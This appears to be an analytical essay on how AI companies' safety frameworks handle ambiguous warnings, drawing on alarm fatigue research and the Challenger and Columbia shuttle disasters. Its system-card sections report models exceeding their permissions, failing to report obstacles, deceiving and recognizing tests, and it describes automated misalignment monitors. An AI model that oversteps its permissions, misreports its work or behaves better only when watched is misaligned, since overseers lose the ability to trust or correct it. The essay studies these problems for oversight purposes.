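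The same doubt now applies to the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. A company can leave such a question open with little risk only if it can apply the stricter safeguards in the meantime, and that will be harder here. ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable expense, but Anthropic has warned that the protections it once planned for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

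### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI can study a model's behavior in one of its five Research Categories, which include sandbagging and undermining safeguards, without adding any safeguards in response.

In the April 2025 framework, none of these categories had a trigger. OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, so even a serious risk stays in the lower tier while it can't be measured. The framework sets no deadline for developing a usable measure.

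None of the five appears to have moved up. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, nineteen months after publishing the framework, it rated them in the same three Tracked Categories. Some risks had earlier moved down. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones. The 2025 revision made self-copying a Research Category and did the same with nuclear and radiological weapons.

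OpenAI has since drafted exploratory tiers for loss of control and begun to publish reports of misaligned behavior. But the 2025 framework does not specify any result that would oblige OpenAI to promote a category, so ten more reports of models undermining their safeguards could leave the category where it is. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to a holding zone for misalignment evidence, although an outsider cannot rule out that OpenAI will soon have a measure good enough to use.

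### Google DeepMind's repeated alerts

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's early-warning alert for its first critical level in cybersecurity, and the company thought a model might reach the level itself within months. Gemini 3 Pro reached the same alert in November 2025, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Each time, Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached the critical level.

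A repeated alert alone is weak evidence of a holding zone. A model can become more capable and still fall between the alert and critical levels, particularly if the company deliberately set the alert level well below the critical one. The alert also requires a response, so the company may have been strengthening its protections all along.

An alert becomes less informative each time it repeats. The first one showed that something had changed, but the third showed only that the models were still somewhere in the same range. Google DeepMind could make the alerts more informative by reporting how close each model was to the critical level and what result on the next test would count as reaching it. Readers could then tell whether a model is steadily approaching that level or has stalled, or whether the test can no longer distinguish the two.

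### Endangered species that wait for protection

AI frameworks are only a few years old, so they offer little evidence about what happens when findings wait for a decade. American conservation law has a much longer record. When someone petitions the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, the Service can find that protection is warranted, not warranted, or "warranted but precluded". Congress added the last option in 1982 for species that deserve protection but have to wait because the Service is busy with more urgent ones.

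Such a species becomes a candidate and gets none of the Endangered Species Act's main legal protections. The Service has to reconsider it every year but can give the same answer each time, so the reviews may never lead to a decision.

The process should take about two years from petition to protection. Emily Puckett and colleagues (2016) studied 1,338 species that the government listed between 1974 and 2014, and found a median wait of 12.1 years. Vertebrates were generally listed faster than plants and invertebrates, which suggests that public appeal mattered as well as risk of extinction. The median includes species that the Service never called "warranted but precluded". It leaves out species that were still waiting or had died out, much as an average for closed findings leaves out those that are never closed.

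The Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group that sues to get species listed, counts more than 40 that went extinct during delays in the listing process. Some of them may already have been beyond saving when the process began.

Lawsuits eventually cleared much of the backlog. In a 2011 settlement with two conservation groups, the Service agreed to decide on 251 candidates by September 2016. It protected many of them and dropped others from the list because it decided they no longer needed protection. It dropped the greater sage-grouse after states, landowners and federal agencies had made a large effort to conserve its habitat. The wait left time for that work, but the Service made its decision because of the deadline.

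The species and AI cases differ in the reason for waiting. For a "warranted but precluded" species, the Service has finished weighing the evidence but lacks the money or staff to act on it. An AI company usually says that the evidence is incomplete. The species record shows that waits can be very long even with yearly reviews, but it cannot show how often a claim to need more evidence is an excuse.

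### Drugs approved before the proof

American drug regulation is closer in this respect, because the missing item is a study. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that it will probably benefit patients. The manufacturer can then sell the drug but must run a further trial to confirm that patients do better.

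In 2022, the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 104 of these approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third had at least one trial past its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were late.

Some of these delays had innocent causes. When doctors can already prescribe a drug, patients are reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and rare diseases have few patients. But the manufacturer earns money while the question stays open, and a bad result could end sales. An AI company that studies a model while selling access to it has the same conflict of interest.

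In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required manufacturers to report their progress about every six months and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. The trial requirement applies when the FDA has the most leverage, because a manufacturer that wants approval has every reason to start the trial promptly.

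A drug company, however, answers to an outside regulator that knows which trial the company must run and when it is due. AI companies mostly choose their own studies and dates, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a study is late. A drug also stays the same, so a confirmatory trial that finishes five years late still applies to the pill patients are taking. The Massachusetts laboratory trial took about eight months from its first session to publication, and by then the models its participants had used were no longer the ones that mattered most.

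## Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to warnings that develops after many earlier warnings required no action. The problem is well known in hospitals, where monitors sound whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure leaves a set range. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient at a prestigious American medical center died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death, according to Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*.

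People can also have good reason to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, put 56 people in a simulated chemical plant control room, where they ordered chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. People answered more than 90% of the alarms when at least 70% were real, and far fewer when half or fewer were real. Their behavior followed their own estimates of how often the alarm was right, and their stated trust in it explained nothing more.

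The main task lasted only 26 minutes, so people probably ignored alarms because they judged them unreliable, not because they were fatigued. When alarms were unreliable, people answered roughly the proportion they believed to be real. But a needless repair and a missed fault lost them the same number of points, so they would have scored higher by ignoring every alarm that was more likely false than real.

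Someone who discounts alarms will respond again if they learn that the alarms have improved, or that missing one would now do much more harm. Someone with alarm fatigue may not notice the alarm at all, so better information about it won't help.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

If danger is rare, even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 cases, it catches 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, about 8%, are real. There is an even chance that the first eight alarms a new employee sees will all be false.

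Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the real ones needed no treatment either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

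An alarm with an 8% chance of being real can still deserve a response. In the earlier example of a company that could halt, add safeguards or continue, safeguards were worthwhile once the chance of danger passed 1%. An employee would therefore be wrong to dismiss an 8% alarm, even though it is probably false.

Staff's habit of discounting alarms can also become outdated. If the share of dangerous cases rises from 1% to 10%, the same test gives 90 real alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 cases, so half of the alarms are now real. Staff used to earlier, weaker models will still expect almost all of them to be false.

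### Graded warnings in the laboratory

A middle tier encourages people to tire of its warnings and to discount them. Companies deliberately set its triggers low to catch weak evidence. Most warnings then require no visible action. Somebody adds the finding to a list, and work on the model continues. The most convincing cases also go to the tier above, so a middle-tier warning is less likely to be real than a warning from a single alarm with the same low trigger.

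The counterargument is that grading shows people which alarms to take seriously. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms" for this purpose in 1988. A yellow warning means only that something might be wrong, so people may not see it as a false alarm when nothing follows.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students in a similar simulated plant. Each student saw 68 alerts, about 29 of them real. One group saw the same red alarm for all 68 alerts and answered 38 on average. Another group saw 16 red alarms, 88% of them real, and 52 yellow warnings, 29% of them real. This group answered all 16 red alarms but only 12 of the yellow warnings. It made fewer wrong decisions overall because it carried out fewer needless repairs, but there was no detectable drop in the number of real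 faults it missed.

These figures imply that about 14 of the real faults triggered red alarms and 15 triggered yellow warnings. The students had no way to check an alert, so the 12 yellow warnings they answered would have included only three or four real faults. The other 11 or 12 faults stayed in the middle level without a response.

Wiczorek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings. When the system had only one alarm level, they answered about 70%. Grading thus made people much more likely to answer top-level alerts, but the overall response rate fell to 47%.

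Another group in the 2014 experiment had four levels, including green. These students responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and only one of 34 yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have reduced the four levels to two and treated yellow as green. *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, later compared graded alarms with a single high-threshold alarm. People missed the fewest dangers with the single alarm, even though the device itself detected fewer of them.

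Four-level advice did no better than yes-or-no advice in Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), in which students searched X-ray images of baggage with a computer's advice. It made no detectable difference when the computer was right 70% or 80% of the time, and led to worse performance at 90%. This is weak evidence, because there were only six students at each level of reliability.

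In the control-room experiment, 44 students had five seconds to respond to each alert and no chance to investigate it, and the penalty for missing a real problem was the same as for responding to a false alarm. An AI safety team can spend days investigating a finding, and missing a dangerous model is far worse than investigating a safe one. The team should therefore respond to a much larger share of its middle-level warnings than the students did. But its time is also limited, and it has the same reason to start with the top level.

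### Two levels of warning in hospitals

Staff in real hospitals also respond more slowly to the lower level. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most severe kind and 132 seconds for a less severe kind. For a quarter of the less severe alarms, it took more than 14 minutes. These alarms stop by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal, so part of the difference is harmless.

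The median response to a severe alarm slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while the response to a less severe one slowed by one second for every five. Some of this slowing may come from workload rather than the alarms, since hours with many alarms are probably also hours with many patients.

Repetition seems to matter as well as the number of alarms. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive-care nurse said that when the same alarm keeps sounding for a patient who has been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it."

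More than 225 hospitals in the Australian state of New South Wales introduced a two-tier system in 2010. If a patient's readings enter the lower, "yellow" zone, such as a systolic blood pressure between 90 and 100, a doctor should review the patient within 30 minutes. If the pressure falls below 90, an emergency team comes at once. Basic and Ní Chróinín (2023), in *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*, studied 3,910 patients at a Sydney hospital where a single junior doctor usually handled the first-tier reviews.

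Of the patients who had only first-tier reviews, 18.5% died in the hospital, compared with 4.7% of those who had no review of either kind. Half of the 38 patients who had five first-tier reviews died. A fifth yellow warning therefore signalled grave danger, although a doctor tired of such calls might easily dismiss it as another false alarm. The patients were 84 years old on average and often frail, so these deaths do not show that the reviews were inadequate. Basic and Ní Chróinín nevertheless suggest that senior doctors should attend the reviews and do so sooner.

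Staff do not always follow the rules for escalating a warning. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* found that staff at one hospital had fully followed the graded protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out the patients for whom the protocol worked.

The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams that staff could call when a patient met set criteria, and 11 to continue as usual. Over six months, the teams did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

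One possible reason is that staff often did not call the team. Only a minority of patients who met the criteria were referred to it, according to a summary of the trial, *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*. The protocol for a later trial, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, reports instead that staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90% of such patients to intensive-care teams. Both could be true if staff kept using their old routes to intensive care instead of the new team.

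Whichever account is right, MERIT is poor evidence of alarm fatigue. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports that the MERIT hospitals had prepared for only four months and that staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, so they had little time to tire of needless calls. The hospital in that paper prepared for a year and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. This suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the failure to call than fatigue does, though surgical patients may also need more calls.

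Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue in hospitals. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that most people in the field accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but that evidence for the size of the effect is lacking.

### Tornado warnings

The evidence from outside hospitals is more mixed. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Holding other factors constant, they found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

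Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if doing so also produced more false alarms. A company that lowers a trigger to catch more of the dangerous models may face the same problem, because weaker responses to alarms can cancel out the benefit of better detection.

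*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The two studies measured different things. Casualty records show what happened to people, but areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons that the analysis missed. Surveys depend on people's accounts of their own behavior. Lim and colleagues also found that residents' beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, which makes it harder to see how that rate could affect their behavior.

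People who review alerts for a living see many warnings and usually find out how they turned out, so they will learn the false alarm rate much faster than a household that gets a few tornado warnings a year. The hospital evidence is therefore the better guide in their case.

### Alerts about AI models

AI companies issue only a few precautionary designations a year, far fewer than the alarms a nurse hears, but these designations could still become uninformative. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI was already assuming in December 2025 that its new models could pose a High risk. Anthropic gives its most capable models ASL-3 safeguards without first settling whether they need them. In the earlier arithmetic, a trigger that all 1,000 cases meet would leave the chance of danger unchanged at 1%. The safeguards may still be worthwhile,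 but the next announcement gives governments and the public no new reason to act.

The clearest case so far is evidence against alarm fatigue. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model in August 2026, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned training run. But this was the first designation at Critical, and it came soon after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the response after several designations would be better evidence about fatigue.

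Automated monitoring of AI models is much more like a hospital ward. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a fragment of text) the model produces. They pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

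Several stages of checking can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors scan a million sessions a day, 10 of which contain a real violation. If they catch nine of these and wrongly flag one harmless session in 1,000, they produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If the automated investigators then pass on 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff receive about eight real alerts and 10 false ones. They have good reason to take each alert seriously, although the system misses two violations instead of one. The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes.

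*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes some hospitals that let experienced nurses screen out high scores that need no new response, because doctors on call might otherwise get an unmanageable number of alerts.

OpenAI's description of its monitoring does not give the number of alerts or the share that are false, so outsiders cannot calculate the workload for its staff. It also mentions no duty to pause after a lower-priority alert. If staff begin to neglect alerts, they will probably neglect the lower-priority ones first, much as the students left most yellow warnings unanswered.

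None of the studies above measured fatigue among AI safety staff. A company could look for it in its own records by comparing how quickly staff handle alerts of the same priority in busy and quiet weeks. It could also plant simulated violations among the real alerts and count how many the staff investigate. If staff investigate fewer as false alarms accumulate, even though the planted violations are no harder to recognize, a more accurate estimate of the false alarm rate will not fix the problem.

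## Normalization of deviance

People can also read a warning carefully, discuss it and decide to accept the risk. If they accept a slightly worse risk each time, they may end up tolerating a danger they would have rejected at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan summarized how NASA first accepted one problem with the rubber O-ring seals, then more and more, "until flying with damaged O-rings became normal and routine".

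The process runs in a cycle. A part performs outside its expected limits, and the organization officially acknowledges a possible danger. Engineers review the evidence, find an explanation and judge the risk acceptable, often with a note to study it further. The next flight returns safely. When another anomaly appears, the engineers compare it with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard. The accepted limit can move a long way in small steps without anyone proposing a large change.

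*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that Vaughan had expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger accident. More than a year into the research, she checked three of the most controversial NASA actions that investigators had called rule violations, and found that all three had followed NASA's own rules. She concluded that the accident came from a mistake. An AI company could likewise follow its safety framework exactly and still come to accept results that it once thought alarming.

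### The O-rings on Challenger

Two O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, with the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. The damage did not come up at the readiness review for the next flight.

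After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol attributed the damage to jets of gas passing through holes in the putty that protected the rings. It calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. It also ordered a formal review of the joints, due by the end of May 1984, but the final answer did not come until August 1985.

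By then the evidence of danger was much stronger. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". An 18-page analysis warned that cold made such leaks more likely, but the one-page chart given to NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature. On a flight that April, the main ring in one joint never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and also damaged the backup ring.

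Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded in July by imposing a "launch constraint". Under NASA's definition, this should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or had sufficient reason to believe it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint meant staff had to "address" the problem at each readiness review by showing whether the latest damage was still within their experience.

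Mulloy continued because the 0.090-inch limit applied only to rings that sealed, and he thought the putty had hidden a faulty seal during the pre-launch leak test. NASA had therefore doubled the test pressure to blow through the putty. But higher pressure also made more holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage in the boosters' nozzle joints had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier pressure increase, and it reached 88% after this one.

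In December 1985, NASA asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error. Because of that entry, the constraint did not come up at the final readiness review.

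Challenger launched five days later, with its joints at about 31°F, and broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The joint that failed was a different type from the one that had prompted the constraint.

### The foam on Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar series of decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident to insulating foam that fell from the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. As shuttles kept returning safely, staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue. They called the strikes "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen the problem before and believed it understood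 it.

NASA could still classify a foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required someone to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, flight STS-112 lost a foot-long piece of foam, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier known loss from that part of the tank. Managers instead gave the team responsible for the tank an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

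The team's report was due on December 5, after the next shuttle's scheduled launch on November 10. Managers later moved the deadline past the following flight too, which was Columbia's. Because the foam loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and the review documents do not mention it. On January 16, 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, and all seven people on board died.

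NASA assigned someone to answer a question about the foam loss by a due date, so it looked as though the agency was managing the problem. But this was a middle tier that let flights continue whether or not the question had been answered. NASA had used the launch constraint on the O-rings in much the same way, since staff could satisfy it and keep flying by discussing the problem again.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA did halt launches for other faults, sometimes for months, when they clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA would not delay the schedule for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. An organization's willingness to stop for an obvious danger is therefore poor evidence that it handles uncertain ones well.

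### Why a safe return proves little

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight seemed to justify lowering the standard for the next. The Columbia board replied that this comparison works only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, but NASA's managers thought they were making reasonable decisions one launch at a time.

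Vaughan describes how the pattern of warnings misled engineers. A flight with little or no damage often followed a damaged one, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage came in unusual conditions, such as record cold, that they did not expect to see again. Other damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

The managers also overestimated how much they could learn from their safe flights. Before the launch that followed STS-112, they noted that foam had never dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights. But the board later found only six earlier flights on which foam was known to have broken off the same part of the tank as the piece that doomed Columbia. The other flights provided little evidence about what a large piece of foam from there would do. Even if each such loss had a one in seven chance of destroying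 the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would be (6/7)⁶, or about 40%.

An AI company can make the same mistake if it releases a model despite a worrying test result and nothing terrible happens. Millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence about what the model would do in the few situations where misbehavior could be disastrous. The company also keeps changing the model, so a good record with one version may not apply to the next.

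### Findings that recur in system cards

AI developers usually release each major model with a system card, which describes how the model performed in safety tests. System cards often compare the new model with its predecessor. This shows what has changed, but it can make a slow deterioration look minor. If a troubling behavior appears in 10% of tests and becomes a fifth more common with each release, it will appear in about 30% after six releases, even though no single card reports a large increase.

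OpenAI's recent record includes a large improvement. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI designed after the incident involving Hugging Face. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

But Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognizes it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported that Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested much more often than Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

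Evaluation awareness could explain some of the fall from 48% to zero. If Astra recognized 90% of the cases as tests and misbehaved as often as Sol in the rest, it would still misbehave in about 5% of all cases. Awareness could therefore explain the whole improvement only if Astra recognized almost every case. This is possible because the cases had a common design. According to a sceptical analysis, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target in the software that ran the test. A model that had learned to recognize this trap could recognize it in every case.

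OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In response, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools. This added monitoring uses significant computing power.

The results were mixed again in November 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. It also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested.

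Anthropic's models have improved on some measures too. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says deception-related behavior fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Destructive actions were also unusually rare, but had more dramatic consequences when they happened. Expected harm can rise even when misbehavior becomes less frequent. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

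*Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) puts evaluation awareness in the same model at 29%. This makes the fall in deception harder to interpret, since a model may be more honest when it suspects it is being tested. A single figure cannot show whether evaluation awareness is increasing from one Claude model to the next.

Repeated findings like these could be a sign of normalization, because developers report the behavior, discuss it and release the model. But OpenAI has taken substantial steps in response, and it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests. NASA did less about the O-rings and never grounded the fleet over them before the accident. Its engineers did change the leak test for the O-rings and drill small holes in the foam to release trapped gas. An organization can make many small repairs while it becomes used to the underlying danger.

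### Telling normalization from learning

An organization must be able to learn that an anomaly is harmless. The shuttle had anomalies in many parts on every flight, and NASA could never have launched if it had waited for a complete explanation of each one. Investigators study the anomalies that ended in disaster, so they rarely hear about the ones that people accepted with good reason. A company needs some way to tell harmless anomalies from dangerous ones beforehand, when the difference is less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

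One sign of learning is an explanation of why the anomaly happens and why it will not become dangerous. When Thiokol found a loose bolt after one flight, it changed its procedures, checked that the change worked and could then close the problem. NASA never understood the foam or the O-rings this well. Engineers had drilled holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was pushing it off, but experiments after the Columbia accident suggested that other causes might also be involved.

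NASA also missed the effect of cold on the O-rings. The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, the data show damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

An explanation of evaluation awareness would identify which clues in a test the model detects and how they affect its behavior. Researchers could remove the suspected clues and rerun the test. If the model then misbehaved more often, its earlier good results would have depended partly on the clues. If it behaved just as well and no longer showed signs of awareness, the company would have better reason to trust the results.

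A correct explanation should also predict what will happen next. Before testing a new model, a company could state how often it expects the model to deceive users or recognize tests. The forecast should be specific. Before the launch that followed STS-112, managers heard that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights", which would have been just as true if the probability had always been dangerously high.

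Thiokol made a precise prediction about the O-rings, and the result contradicted it. Mulloy explained the 0.171-inch erosion as a special case caused by the leak test at the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for that joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the others. When a prediction fails, a company should review every decision that relied on the same reasoning, even if it can explain the result.

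Before it sees the next result, the company should also set a limit and decide what it will do if a model exceeds it. Without a fixed limit, worse results can come to seem normal, which the Columbia board compared to an elastic waistband. For evaluation awareness, a company could decide that good scores on its alignment tests will no longer count in favor of release if the model shows signs of recognizing more than a certain share of those tests. Above that limit, the company would have to find better evidence or withhold the model.

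OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no such limit for its Research Categories. Apollo already had the results when it judged its tests of Astra uninformative. The judgment was reasonable, but it did not commit OpenAI to treat the next model's scores the same way.

New evidence may justify changing a limit set in advance, but that evidence should be independent of the result that exceeded the limit. Thiokol's original limit had some independent support, since a laboratory test had shown that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. A later test supported a figure of 0.125 inches. Neither test could justify accepting a loss of 0.171 inches, and the ring that lost that much had not sealed at all.

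## Thresholds that move upward

A limit set in advance stops a company from getting used to bad results only if the limit stays fixed. Threshold drift happens when a trigger, or the response it requires, becomes less strict without new evidence that the danger is smaller. When there is such evidence, the change is recalibration, and a company that refused to make it would be keeping a mistaken rule.

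In the earlier example of choosing between continuing and halting, a dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm and halting lost 100, so the company should halt once the chance of danger passed 10%. If research shows that the harm would be only 500 units, the company should raise the trigger to 20%. If it raises the trigger to 20% without learning anything new, it will continue with a model that has a 15% chance of being dangerous, and accept an expected loss of 150 units to avoid a loss of 100.

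Outsiders rarely see such a calculation, but they can ask whether the company had new evidence about the danger, whether it decided on the change before a model came near the threshold, and whether the required response shrank. Timing matters because a company that knows where its model will fall can set the threshold to suit the model. A late change may still be right, since people often read a threshold carefully for the first time when a model approaches it.

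A company can separately revise the trigger, the response, and the evidence it requires before deciding that a model is below a trigger or has good enough safeguards. Many revisions tighten one of these and loosen another.

### OpenAI's rule about "medium" risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. The April 2025 version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets OpenAI release a model with High capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk", which makes it look as though the permitted risk rose by a level.

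But the two versions use different scales. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test each model with and without safeguards, and the release rule used the score with safeguards. In one example from the 2023 document, a model that scores High for persuasion drops to Medium once safeguards are added and is approved for release. Since 2025, the level has described only what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. A model with High ability in biology would now keep that label after release, although under the old rule the same model with the same safeguards could have been released as Medium.

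The larger change was in how OpenAI would show that its safeguards worked. Under the 2023 rule, it would rerun its danger tests with the safeguards on and see whether the score fell. A critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls this approach "deeply confused" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Safeguards that usually block plain requests for dangerous help can fail against a user who knows a way around them. A model that refuses 99 of 100 plain requests would look almost harmless when retested, even if a skilled attacker could get its full help. OpenAI had promised to test for the "worst known case", so the size of this weakness depended partly on how hard its testers tried to get around the safeguards.

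The 2025 version gives more weight to whether safeguards can withstand attack, but it doesn't say how much assurance is enough. The LessWrong critic points out that "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger. OpenAI replaced a poor test that had a fixed passing mark with a better one that has none, so the standard can become laxer without any revision.

The earlier framework also promised that independent auditors would check the results. Under the 2025 version, outside review happens if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The critic considers this weaker but more honest, arguing that OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

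### Triggers that moved both ways

OpenAI also rewrote the triggers. The table compares the parts of three thresholds that changed most.

| Threshold | Trigger in 2023 | Trigger in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects | Does this in many well-defended critical systems | Easier to reach |
| Biology, High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps people with basic training create any threat | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Harder to reach |
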